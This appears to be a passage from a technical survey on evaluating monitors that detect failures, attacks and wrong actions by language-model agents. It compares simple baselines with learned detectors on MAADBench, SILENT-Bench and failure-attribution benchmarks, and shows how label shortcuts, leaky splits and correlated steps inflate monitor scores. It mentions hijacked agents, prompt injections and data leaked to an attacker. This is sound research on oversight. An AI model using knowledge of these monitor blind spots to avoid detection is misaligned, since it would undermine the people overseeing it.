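When Poursafaei and colleagues used these harder fakes, the version of EdgeBank that stores every past pair did much worse, as the formula predicts. The version that stores only recent pairs did better than every neural network on five datasets. The neural network whose predictions were most like EdgeBank's also had the largest drop in performance, which suggests that it had been relying on memorised pairs.

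The same problem could affect a test of agent monitors. If the test creates anomalies by sending messages to random recipients, a lookup table will do very well, but it would miss a hijacked agent that sends harmful instructions to a colleague it contacts every day.

EdgeBank is now a weak baseline for its own task. *HyperEvent* (2025) reports that it performs much worse than modern learned models on several datasets, and warns that a poor baseline can make new models look better than they are. Other simple methods have held up better. *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?* (2025) cites earlier work in which rules based on popularity and recency beat leading models on several datasets. *Base3* (2025) notes that ranking recipients by recent popularity suits networks where interest shifts quickly, while EdgeBank suits those where the same pairs recur.

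The strongest simple method so far comes from *Do Temporal Link Predictors Need Learned Memory?* (Qarkaxhija and Scholtes, 2026). The method counts how popular each recipient is, how often a sender has chosen it, and which recipient tends to follow which across all senders. The last count lets it predict pairs that have never interacted. A formula with 9 to 13 learned weights combines the counts with measures of recency.

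The table shows four of the 16 datasets. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the true recipient's position in the ranking, expressed as a percentage.

| Dataset | EdgeBank | Best simple heuristic | Weighted counts | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits | 64.4 | 82.1 | 82.8 | 82.7 |
| Enron emails | 15.6 | 84.7 | 86.8 | 37.9 |
| Student messages | 32.4 | 52.8 | 51.6 | 24.5 |
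| LastFM | 2.6 | 16.6 | 32.8 | 15.6 |

On the Enron emails, the best neural network scores more than twice as high as EdgeBank but less than half as high as the weighted counts. Beating one simple baseline is therefore weak evidence that a task needs a neural network.

The counts had the best score on seven of the 16 datasets and trailed the best published neural network on eight. Part of their lead came from updating after every interaction. When Qarkaxhija and Scholtes updated them only once every 200 interactions, the counts led on four datasets.

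### Sensor readings

Sensor data allows a more direct comparison, because the task is anomaly detection itself. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, tested four simple baselines:

- whether any sensor leaves the range seen in training
- the length of the vector of current readings
- the distance to the single nearest training example
- the error of a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which normal readings vary most and measures how far a new reading lies from them

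They compared these with six deep models published between 2018 and 2022: DAGMM, OmniAnomaly, USAD, GDN, TranAD and Anomaly Transformer. The data came from a water-treatment testbed (SWaT), a water-distribution testbed (WADI, in versions with 127 and 112 sensors) and 28 servers (SMD). The scores below are F1 on individual time points.

| Method | SWaT | WADI, 127 sensors | WADI, 112 sensors | SMD |
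|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Sensor out of range | 0.231 | 0.101 | 0.465 | 0.132 |
| Vector length | 0.782 | 0.281 | 0.513 | 0.404 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.782 | 0.281 | 0.568 | 0.463 |
| PCA error | 0.833 | 0.501 | 0.655 | 0.572 |
| Best deep model (GDN) | 0.810 | 0.347 | 0.571 | 0.526 |

PCA error beat all six deep models on every dataset. Nearest-neighbour distance beat most of them but never GDN. On SWaT and the larger WADI dataset, nearest-neighbour distance got the same score as vector length, which involves no comparison with past examples. The anomalies it caught there were probably just large readings.

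The nearest neighbour was much more useful on four blood-pressure recordings with artificial anomalies, where it scored between 0.786 and 0.973 by comparing windows of five consecutive readings. Vector length scored at most 0.061, because the anomalies were not unusually large. Detecting them depends on the shape of the signal, which a store of past windows captures.

All of these F1 scores are optimistic because Sarfraz and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing each method's threshold on the labelled test data. They also say researchers should stop using SWaT because it is flawed. But choosing thresholds this way also helped the deep models, and a further experiment suggests that those models gained little from their complexity. A linear model trained to imitate GDN's output on SWaT scored 0.808, compared with GDN's 0.810.

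### Wrong actions by language-model agents

The most direct evidence on language-model agents is much less favourable to nearest neighbours. It comes from *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a team of agents solves escape-room puzzles. One agent picks out the real clue among fakes, another solves the maths or coding problem in it, and a third uses the answer to adjust an instrument such as a thermometer. In the hardest rooms, a planner also chooses the order of the puzzles. The software generates each puzzle and its answers, so it can label every action as right or wrong without a human.

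The researchers tested 25 detection methods on 17,180 actions, of which 19.68% were wrong. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4.

| Labels available | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random scores | 0.494 |
| None | Local outlier factor (compares how crowded an item's surroundings are with those of its neighbours) | 0.378 |
| None | Nearest neighbours | 0.488 |
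| None | Gemma 4 language models, zero-shot (no examples in the prompt) | 0.542 to 0.596 |
| Normal actions only | One-class support vector machine (draws a boundary around normal data) | 0.600 |
| Normal actions only | DOMINANT (a neural network that reconstructs the graph of agents and messages) | 0.702 |
| 5% of anomalies | DeepSAD (a neural network that pulls normal items together and pushes known anomalies away) | 0.803 |
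| All | XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 0.878 |

Nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.488, with a standard deviation of 0.038 across splits of the data, which is no better than chance. Their F1 was slightly better than that of random scores, at 0.239 compared with 0.176. Each method flagged its top-ranked actions, up to the number of real anomalies, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal. This means about 24% of the nearest-neighbour alerts were correct, compared with 18% of random ones.

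Ma and colleagues gave the nearest-neighbour method unlabelled data in which about a fifth of the actions were wrong, so the closest match to a wrong action could be another wrong action. The test therefore did not measure distance from trusted runs. A cleaner set of past examples might have helped, but success was not guaranteed, since two of the methods that trained only on normal actions scored below 0.43.

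The features may have been a bigger problem. Each action's vector contained token counts, response times and a 384-number text embedding. The embedding covered all the agents' output from the start of the run through that action, so a late action contributed only a small part of the embedded text. By default, the embedding model also cuts off its input after 256 tokens. Unless the researchers changed this setting, the embedding left out the text of many late actions.

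#### Actions from the same run on both sides

The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the actions to the training set and 20% to the test set, without keeping runs or rooms together. An average run has eight or nine actions, so almost every test action has another action from its own run in the training data. Each room also appears in several runs, because all five models played it with and without tools.

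The effect probably differs by method. Two actions from one run share much of their text, so a test action may be close to other actions from its run whether or not it is a mistake, which would weaken nearest neighbours. A classifier trained on labels could benefit, because one mistake often causes others later in the run. If the classifier can recognise the run from the shared text, the labels of that run's training actions help it predict the label of the test action. The benchmark has no results for a split by room, so we cannot tell how much of XGBoost's 0.878 comes from recognising runs.

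#### Some kinds of action fail more often

The type of action also affects the scores. The agents get 42.7% of instrument adjustments wrong but only 0.5% of the final checks on whether a puzzle is solved. A method can therefore get a high AUROC by ranking all adjustments above all checks, without distinguishing right adjustments from wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues also report the AUROC within each of the seven action types, which removes this advantage.

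| Method | All actions together | Average within action types |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.378 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.488 | 0.55 |
| DOMINANT | 0.702 | 0.45 |
| XGBoost | 0.878 | 0.78 |

Within a single type of action, DOMINANT's lead over nearest neighbours disappears. Its overall score seems to come from separating types of action, and within a type it does slightly worse than chance on average. Nearest neighbours improve a little within a type, though their average of 0.55 is still poor. They reach 0.68 on the maths and coding problems, where XGBoost scores 0.72. A monitor that compared each action only with stored actions of the same type would probably do better than the one in the benchmark.

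The failure rates also give a baseline for the methods that used labels. If the five actions in a puzzle are about equally common, scoring each action by its type's failure rate would produce an AUROC of about 0.8, roughly matching DeepSAD and within 0.1 of XGBoost. This rule needs labels to estimate the rates, but it ignores everything the agents wrote.

Labels still clearly helped. The best method without labels scored 0.596, and full labels added 0.28, compared with about 0.20 on an earlier benchmark of ordinary tabular data. Even when we compare only actions of the same type, XGBoost is well ahead of nearest neighbours. However, labels are expensive to obtain outside a benchmark with generated answers.

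### Event codes and open-ended text

Scoring by distance to the nearest past example works when normal behaviour repeats and harmful behaviour does not. System calls nearly meet this condition. A program's code is mostly fixed, so it repeatedly produces the same short sequences of calls, and a small table soon covers nearly all of them. Once the table is that complete, a missing sequence is rare enough to be worth investigating. In system logs, many normal lines match a stored line exactly and so score zero.

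Agents rarely write the same text twice. Two agents can solve the same problem correctly in different words, and each new customer brings new names, amounts and complaints. Nearly every item is therefore some distance from even the nearest past example, and that distance depends largely on topic, wording and length.

A serious mistake may change very little of the text. In one MAADBench puzzle, the agent must raise a thermometer reading of 88 °C by 1,000,016 kelvins. A change of one kelvin equals a change of one degree Celsius, so the correct reading is 1,000,104 °C. An agent that wrongly subtracts 273 to convert the units would answer 999,831 °C. The two answers could come with almost identical explanations, and a general-purpose text embedding would place them close together.

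Long vectors make small differences harder to detect. Suppose each feature of a normal item varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and an anomaly shifts one feature by 3. The shift adds 9 to the expected squared distance from any stored example. With two features, that squared distance normally varies with a standard deviation of 4, so the shift is noticeable. With 384 features, the standard deviation is 55, so the shift is hard to distinguish from normal variation. The numbers in a real embedding are not independent, which makes the problem less severe than in this example.

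Better features can help. Naagarajan and Streif's detector, which measures distance in the model's internal activations instead of its text, performed well above chance. It scored whole customer-service runs, though, so its result is not directly comparable with those from MAADBench.

Converting text to event codes makes behaviour repeat more often, but it can also remove evidence of an attack. If the refund monitor stores only tool names, an email to the attacker looks like any other email. If it stores full addresses, every new customer triggers an alert. Storing whether the address belongs to the customer on the order would distinguish the attacker from a new customer with a very small table, but only because the designer already knew that the recipient mattered.

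## Rules with nothing to fit: length, position and keywords

Nearest-neighbour baselines and tables of counts need past runs. A zero-parameter rule needs only the run it is scoring. It might count the run's steps, search the run for a phrase such as "a human will take over", or always attribute a failure to the last step.

Writing such a rule still involves choices, such as treating long runs as more suspicious than short ones and setting a threshold for alerts. Anyone who makes these choices after looking at the labels has fitted the rule to the data, even without a training algorithm.

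### One line of code

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, tried very simple rules on sensor and server data. They called a problem trivial if one line of MATLAB could find the anomalies using only basic operations such as differences, means and maxima. On a popular Yahoo benchmark, one-liners solved 316 of the 367 series (86.1%), which was roughly as good as the published results, including those of deep models.

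The one-liner flags a reading when it differs from the previous one by more than a limit, which can depend on the size of other nearby changes. For 193 of the series, a fixed limit was enough, which makes the rule essentially the persistence baseline with a threshold.

These one-liners do have parameters, though. Wu and Keogh found the constants by brute-force search, separately for each series, so the 86.1% is not evidence that anyone could have set them in advance. It still shows that the labelled anomalies in most of these series were just unusual jumps. A high score on such data is weak evidence that a deep model has learned anything subtle, although, as they acknowledge, it does not show that the model is useless.

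Some of the NASA spacecraft series in the same study need the opposite rule. In these series the anomaly is a frozen signal, which one line of code can catch by checking for three equal readings in a row. Persistence would give a frozen signal the lowest possible anomaly score.

Short programs can also do well on harder data. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, Berghaus (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 revise a short program about 100 times in an hour, using the program's score on artificial anomalies as feedback. He did this once for single-sensor series and once for multi-sensor series. He tested the two resulting programs on TSB-AD, a benchmark with 16 families of datasets. They scored best on nine families by VUS-PR, which summarises precision and recall over many thresholds. Time-RCD, a pretrained neural network, scored best on three.

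The programs train no network, but they do estimate parameters from the training data. The single-sensor program describes each window of readings with 19 numbers, mostly about how the signal's energy is divided between low and high frequencies. It then measures how far those numbers lie from their average over normal windows, allowing for how they usually vary together. For each window size, it estimates 19 means and 190 variances and covariances. The program is therefore a distance method like those in the previous section, with better features. When Berghaus replaced the 19 numbers with a standard set of features, the program's average VUS-PR on the single-sensor series fell from 53.9 to 28.4.

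Its lead also depends on the benchmark. On TAB, another collection of time series, k-means clustering beat it on the precision-based measures for single-sensor data. Neither benchmark tests it on logs from AI agents.

### Run length as a failure detector

The most direct test of zero-parameter rules on language-model agents is SILENT-Bench, which Naagarajan and Streif built to study silent failures. A Llama-3.1-8B agent handled airline and retail requests from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, while another language model played the customer. A run counted as a success only if the database ended in the state that the correct actions would have produced, no matter how confident the agent's closing message was. Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded, and these served as the trusted runs.

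The table shows AUROC for detecting failed runs. The within-domain average is the mean of the airline and retail figures, weighted by the number of pairs of one failed and one successful run in each domain.

| Method | All runs | Airline | Retail | Within-domain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 | 0.59 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 | 0.67 |
| Text embedding, distance from trusted runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 | 0.65 |
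| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 | 0.47 |
| Internal activations, distance from trusted runs | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 | 0.79 |

Transcript length predicts failure on the airline tasks because agents that fail there work longer before giving up. On the retail tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones. But the retail data contain only 18 successes, so the standard error of the 0.456 result is about 0.07. It is safer to read this as length carrying no information there than as evidence that short retail runs are suspicious.

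The pooled figures in the first column can reflect differences between domains as well as between runs. The agent succeeded in 46 of 200 airline runs but only 18 of 460 retail runs, so a rule that flagged every retail run and no airline run would have an AUROC of 0.73 on the pooled data. That is higher than either transcript length or step count, even though the rule can't distinguish any two runs in the same domain. Within domains, step count drops to 0.67 while the activations stay at 0.79, so the activations' lead over step count is larger than in the pooled data.

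Part of that lead may still come from length. To check, Naagarajan and Streif regressed each run's activation score on the logarithm of its transcript length and ranked the runs by what the regression left unexplained. The AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. The lower figure measures only what activations add to transcript length, so it does not show that activations are worse than step count, which scored 0.716. The adjustment did not control for the number of steps, which was the better of the two length rules and tends to raise any score that is a maximum over steps. The planned significance tests compared activations with transcript length and text, but not with step count.

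#### Keywords, errors and repeated calls

Three other simple rules check for specific signs of trouble. The scores for the first two come from 165 separate runs in which GPT-4o played the customer, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

Searching for phrases that suggest the agent gave up had an AUROC of 0.594. For a yes-or-no rule, this means the share of runs with such a phrase was only 19 percentage points higher among failed runs than among successful ones. Some τ-bench tasks require no change to the database, so an agent can correctly end a run by handing the customer to a human.

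Checking whether any tool call returned an error did better, at 0.684, but the confidence interval runs from 0.563 to 0.805 because there were only 21 successful runs. On the main 660 runs, counting repeated tool calls and repeated transitions between tools scored 0.570. Such repetition appeared in 14% of successful runs and only 27% of failed ones, since an agent that gives up early stops before it can loop.

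The activations also did worse when there were fewer signs of failure. The researchers combined runs from both customer models and compared 62 successes with 73 failures that had no tool error. The AUROC for activations was 0.624, still above chance, while the interval for the text embedding included 0.5.

#### Why the language-model judge did badly

The judge, Mistral-Small-24B, read the full transcripts and labeled 99% of runs as failures. The 0.433 comes from ranking runs by the probability of failure the judge assigned. The judge had no access to the task's correct outcome or the database, so it often lacked the information it needed to assess a run.

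In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs from a simulated support desk and showed a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, and it flagged the original correct runs equally often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of these kinds and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. The result covers one model and one prompt, with artificial faults in a scripted setting, but it shows how much a judge depends on its input and instructions.

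#### Customers and arithmetic

Replacing the GPT-4o simulated customer with Qwen2.5-32B, while keeping the agent's settings the same, lowered the text embedding's AUROC from 0.805 to 0.547. The AUROC for the activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810. A monitor that reads text may partly be responding to how the customer writes.

Activations beat length less consistently on other tasks. Naagarajan and Streif also tested agents that had a calculator on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. A silent failure in these tests is a wrong answer that raises no error.

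| Task and agent model | Runs | Transcript length | Internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,319 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-Small-24B | 300 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B | 300 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 191 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| FinQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 191 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| FinQA, Mistral-Small-24B | 191 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

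Activations do better than length in four of these comparisons, worse in two and equally well in one. Their clearest advantage is on the largest dataset, but counting characters works better for the Llama agent on GSM8K. Measuring length also requires only a log, whereas using activations requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model through an API usually lack.

### Long runs and hard tasks

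Several studies of coding agents have found that failed runs are longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer for three agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found the same for all 19 agents they studied, with failed runs 14.0% to 111.9% longer.

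But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps on average (44.0, compared with 39.6 for the unsuccessful ones). Hard tasks lead to long runs whether or not the agent succeeds, and agents fail at them more often. Some of the link between length and failure may therefore come from task difficulty rather than from anything going wrong in the run.

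*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) separates these two factors by using datasets in which the same agent attempts each task several times. In one example, an agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. A monitor that ignored what happened in each run and scored it by its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, would rank 81 of the 100 pairs of failed and successful runs correctly, tie 18 and get one wrong. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be 0.90. Within either task, every run would have the same score, so the AUROC would be 0.50.

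On 80,036 real runs, a score of this kind reached 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks. It would help decide which tasks to give the agent, but not which attempt to stop.

Run length behaved similarly early in a run. On 500 coding tasks with ten attempts each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared a classifier that used only the length so far with classifiers trained on the model's activations. After one, three, five and ten turns, the length classifier's overall AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best activation classifier's. Among attempts at the same task, length scored only 0.502 to 0.503, and activations averaged 0.513. After the first turn, much of a run's text is the task description, so the length classifier was probably recognising tasks.

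Their length classifier has fitted weights, but a plain length count is equally confounded with task difficulty. The same problem affects monitors that do not appear to use length. When the researchers rebuilt the early-warning monitor of Cho and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.630 at a checkpoint a quarter of the way through each run, and 0.566 at a fixed turn that gave it a similar amount of input. Placing a checkpoint at a quarter of the run requires knowing the run's final length, which alone scored 0.614.

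These results do not contradict SILENT-Bench. Its activation classifiers received at most ten turns of a coding agent's work, while Naagarajan and Streif's detector scores finished customer-service runs. Signs of failure within a task tend to get stronger later in a run. SILENT-Bench also contains repeated attempts at its tasks, but its detection scores compare failures with successes from different tasks. It is unknown how well step count or activations separate two attempts at the same SILENT-Bench task.

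### Always blaming the last step

After a run fails, developers want to know where it went wrong. This task is called failure attribution, and its benchmarks label one step of each failed run as decisive and test whether a method picks that step.

Wu and Keogh had already found a related problem in the Yahoo and NASA data. Many machines run until they break, so a recording often ends soon after the anomaly, and a rule that always flags the last point is frequently right. They called this run-to-failure bias.

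In SILENT-Bench, the bias comes mostly from the labels. Naagarajan and Streif find the decisive step by replaying a failed run and checking, after each change the agent made to the database, whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. The decisive step is the first change after which they cannot. If the refund agent had irreversibly cancelled the customer's order, the cancellation would be the decisive step.

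Most failures are omissions, where the agent stops, so they have no such step. By convention, the label then goes to the point where the agent gave up, either the hand-off to a human or the last tool call. This can be arbitrary. In the refund stream, the email in step 4 leaks the data, but it would get the label because it is the last tool call.

The researchers tested attribution on a smaller set of failed runs from several agent models. On the three Llama splits, where most failures are of the give-up kind, always picking the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. To give credit only for doing better than this, they define:

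positional lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

The positional rules pick the first, middle or last step without reading anything. Lift is a skill score that measures a result relative to the best of these three rules. Choosing the best rule on the same runs used to test it would slightly favour the rules, so the researchers also chose it on a random half of the runs and tested it on the other half. This changed the lift very little.

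The 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed 34 airline runs. Picking the last step is right in 30 of them (88%), and picking the step whose activations lie furthest from normal is right in 18 (53%). The lift is 0.53 − 0.88 = −0.35.

Even the activation method's 53% overstates how well it works, because 14 of the 34 runs have only one step and every method gets those right. On the other 20 runs, the last-step rule is right 16 times and the activation method four times, while random guessing would be right about three times.

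| Failed runs | Number | Best positional rule | Best method that reads the run | Positional lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, airline | 34 | last, 0.88 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| Llama 8B, retail | 110 | last, 0.96 | 0.12 | −0.85 |
| Llama 70B, airline | 39 | last, 0.67 | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| Qwen 7B, airline | 47 | last, 0.15 | 0.32 | +0.17 |
| Gemma 27B, airline | 27 | last, 0.41 | 0.44 | +0.04 |

The Qwen agent more often failed by making a harmful change, so its decisive steps were less concentrated at the end. GPT-4o, as a judge, beat the last-step rule on the Qwen agent by 0.17, but the gain was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The Gemma result was indistinguishable from zero.

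On the 34 airline runs, the judge, Mistral-Small-24B, first scored 0.41, which is what it would get from the 14 single-step runs alone. It scored 0.85 once its prompt explained the convention that the decisive step of an abandoned task is the point of giving up. Much of its apparent failure to understand the runs came from using a different definition of "decisive". It had tended to pick an early cause, which a developer might well find more useful.

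The last-step rule also loses its advantage on the minority of failures where replay confirms a decisive step. On 38 of these, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing, which does well because the runs are short. The rule's confidence interval is 29% to 61%, so position could still carry some information, but far less than on the retail runs, where accuracy was 96%.

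The share of failures with a confirmable step varies greatly. It was 36% for the Llama agent on airline tasks, 2% for the same agent on retail tasks, and 87% for GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The last-step rule's success on SILENT-Bench therefore may not carry over to other agents.

### Labels made by inserting errors

Some benchmarks avoid the ambiguity by inserting an error at a known step, but this creates other regularities that a simple rule can use. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, which contains 6,257 text runs of this kind from eight agent systems. For each system, they used other tasks to choose between a rule that picks the final step and one that picks the step before it. The chosen rule was right in 51.4% of runs overall and in 78.8% of runs from MathChat, which solves maths problems.

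On ALFAgent, which plays text games about household tasks, the same rule was right in only two of 311 runs, but picking the last step that contains any written reasoning found the inserted error in 310. Each error was inserted by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt and then resuming the run. The resumed steps contained no reasoning, so this second rule detects where the run was restarted, whatever the mistake was.

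Language models trained on these labels learned the same shortcut. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models, which then scored 99.7% to 100% on the original data, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. When they filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text, the smaller model lost about 98 percentage points, the larger one lost 31 to 36, and GPT-4.1 lost four.

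Wording can also reveal an inserted error. In 46 of the 53 ALFAgent runs where the error was a loop, the reasoning at the faulty step began "Repetitive loop". A keyword search would probably have found most of these errors. GPT-4.1, the judge, found only eight of the 53, so it was evidently not using the keyword. It found 175 of the 257 other errors, which had no such phrase.

A method can do worse than a simple rule overall and still find errors that the rule misses. On 168 runs of an agent that answers questions about videos, a rule that always picks the last step as the error beat GPT-4.1 by seven percentage points. GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that the rule missed, but missed 39 that the rule found.

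The choice of metric also affects how a simple rule compares with a model. In Aegis, a benchmark where several agents may share the blame, blaming every agent had an F1 score of 49.2%, almost equal to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

### Systems that beat the position rules

Positional rules are much weaker on the original Who&When benchmark, whose labels mostly fall in the early or middle part of a run. Naagarajan and Streif found that six of ten published results were clearly better than the best of their three rules. On the 126 runs that come from automatically generated agent teams, always picking the first step is right 15.9% of the time. RAFFLES, a system in which language models reason about possible faults, reaches 51.6%, and AgenTracer, a model trained for attribution, reaches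 42.9%.

The size of these gains depends on the choice of rule. Always picking the second step is right 26.0% of the time on the same runs. Choosing the second step requires labels, so this rule has one fitted parameter, but it still doesn't use the content of the runs. RAFFLES and AgenTracer remain well ahead of it, while the best result from the benchmark's original paper, 25.4%, is slightly below it.

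Language models also beat positional rules on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a maths solution. On its school-maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right 52% of the time, compared with 19% for the best positional rule. The label marks a mistake in the text, so a model can find it by reading, but an agent that quietly gives up may leave no comparable mistake. No one has tested the published specialist systems on the SILENT-Bench failures that have a confirmed decisive step, because the developers have not released the models.

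## How time dependence inflates a monitor's score

Neighbouring steps of a run tend to resemble each other, and many quantities rise or fall steadily from a run's start to its end. Both can make a monitor look better in a test than it will be in use. The test data may nearly duplicate the training data, thousands of steps may provide little independent evidence, or the anomaly score may rise during every run, even when nothing goes wrong.

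### Neighbours on both sides of a random split

If a researcher trains a monitor on a random 80% of all steps and tests it on the rest, the monitor will have trained on the step just before or just after 96% of the test steps. Both neighbours of a test step are also in the test data only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Overlapping windows make this worse, because two windows of 20 steps that start one step apart share 19 of them.

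For example, a monitor might score each step by its distance from stored normal steps, on a stream with many independent features, each a first-order series with r = 0.9. By the formula for persistence error, the squared distance between consecutive steps averages a tenth of that between unrelated steps. Normal test steps whose neighbours are stored therefore score much lower than steps from a new run would, and a threshold based on those scores would flag most of a new run. Anomalous steps from runs outside the training data have no stored neighbours, so the test overstates the gap between normal and anomalous scores.

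A random split favours methods that can memorise their training data. Persistence gains nothing from it because it isn't fitted to training data. In tests on body-sensor data, *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (2019) found that overlapping windows raised the F1 of nearest neighbours and decision trees by about 10% on average under random cross-validation. The scores of two classifiers that keep only a summary of each class barely changed. *Too Good To Be True* (2023) reports that performance on the same kind of task fell by 5.4% to 33.6% when the evaluation kept related windows together.

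The right way to split the data depends on what the monitor has to do. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage relative to the time of the prediction, the target population and the intended use, so a split that is fair for one purpose can be leaky for another.

| Split | What test and training data still share | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps | run, task, agent, period | filling in missing steps of known runs |
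| By run | task, agent, period | new runs of familiar tasks |
| By task | agent, period | new tasks for a familiar agent |
| By agent | often tasks and period | new agents |
| By time | agent, most tasks | the same agents later on |

A split by time also needs a gap, because otherwise the first test step comes right after the last training step. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes a form of cross-validation that divides a series into contiguous blocks and drops the observations next to each test block. In a first-order series where adjacent values have correlation r, values k steps apart have correlation r to the power k. At r = 0.9, this falls below 0.05 after 29 steps, but at r = 0.99, only after 299. A monitor that reads windows needs a gap one window longer. Runs that start fresh need no gap between them, but runs may need one if the agent carries memory from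 one to the next.

Splitting the data by run is often not enough for language-model agents, because they attempt the same tasks many times. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained a neural network to recognise attacked sessions from 80 tasks. The split kept each session whole, so no run appeared in both the training and test sets.

| Input | AUROC, random sessions | AUROC, no shared tasks |
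|---|---|---|
| Tool names and other metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of arguments and results | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With metadata alone, most of the apparent skill came from recognising tasks. Even the score of 0.891 may be too high. The normal sessions came from eight language models, while the attacks all targeted one, so the network could raise its score by recognising the model, even with the data split by task.

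*AgentDrift* (2026), a dataset of 12,536 runs with labelled prompt injections, has the same problem in its standard split, where every task template appears in the training, validation and test sets. According to its documentation, this split measures generalisation across runs, not tasks. *DriftNet* (2026), a detector built on this dataset, uses a second split that shares no templates between these sets.

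The size of the leak varies, so it is worth measuring. Evaluations that always train on the past and test on the future have less training data in their early rounds, which lowers the score for a reason unrelated to leakage. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) controls for this by comparing them with evaluations that use the same training sizes but shuffle the rows, so the remaining difference is the effect of time order. Time order had no effect on exchange-rate data, and in a test of click prediction, keeping each advertisement's records together changed the AUROC by only about 0.01.

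### What 10,000 correlated steps are worth

Even with a clean split, correlated test steps carry less information than their number suggests. If n independent values have variance s², their mean has variance s²/n. In a first-order series each value also shares information with its neighbours, and for long series the variance becomes:

variance of the mean ≈ (s²/n)(1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = (s²/n) × (1 + r)/(1 − r)

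The effective sample size is the number of independent values that would give the same variance:

effective n ≈ n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

| r | Effective size of 10,000 steps | Confidence interval, relative to independent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.0 times as wide |
| 0.5 | 3,333 | 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 526 | 4.4 times |
| 0.99 | 50 | 14.1 times |

Suppose a monitor flags 10% of 10,000 normal steps. If the steps were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate would run from 9.4% to 10.6%. If alerts on consecutive steps are correlated at r = 0.9, the interval runs from 7.4% to 12.6%. A simple baseline that flags 11.5% would look worse than the monitor under the first interval, but the second interval includes 11.5%, so the baseline may not be worse.

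The r in this formula is calculated from the quantity being averaged, here the alerts, not from the raw stream. In a first-order series, the errors of the best one-step forecast are independent, so each counts as a full observation. Distances from the long-run mean stay correlated, so each adds less information. Two monitors can therefore have very different effective sample sizes on the same stream.

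The formula also applies only when correlation fades with distance, but some correlation in agent runs does not fade. For example, a talkative customer or a hard task affects every step of a run. Suppose 10,000 steps come from 20 runs of 500 steps, and any two steps in the same run have a correlation of 0.1. The effective size is 10,000/(1 + 499 × 0.1), or about 196. Longer runs would barely increase this number, since the effective size of 20 such runs cannot exceed 200.

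#### Resampling whole runs

The bootstrap does not require estimating these correlations. It draws a new sample from the test data with replacement, recomputes the metric, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. When steps within a run are correlated, each draw should take a whole run to preserve that correlation. To compare a monitor with a baseline, one scores both on the same drawn runs and records the difference each time.

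*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes it a rule to resample "the cluster and never the row", because a bootstrap over correlated rows repeats the mistake of treating them as independent. One comparison had 670 model outputs but only 52 prompts, and the paper based the interval on 52. This makes the interval about 3.6 times as wide as one based on 670.

For monitors of language-model agents, *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) resampled whole runs and got AUROC intervals about 0.11 wide. Its three best signals for a GPT-4o-mini agent had AUROCs of 0.723, 0.717 and 0.707, so their order could easily be due to chance. A paired comparison on the same resampled runs could still detect a difference between them if their errors tend to occur in the same runs.

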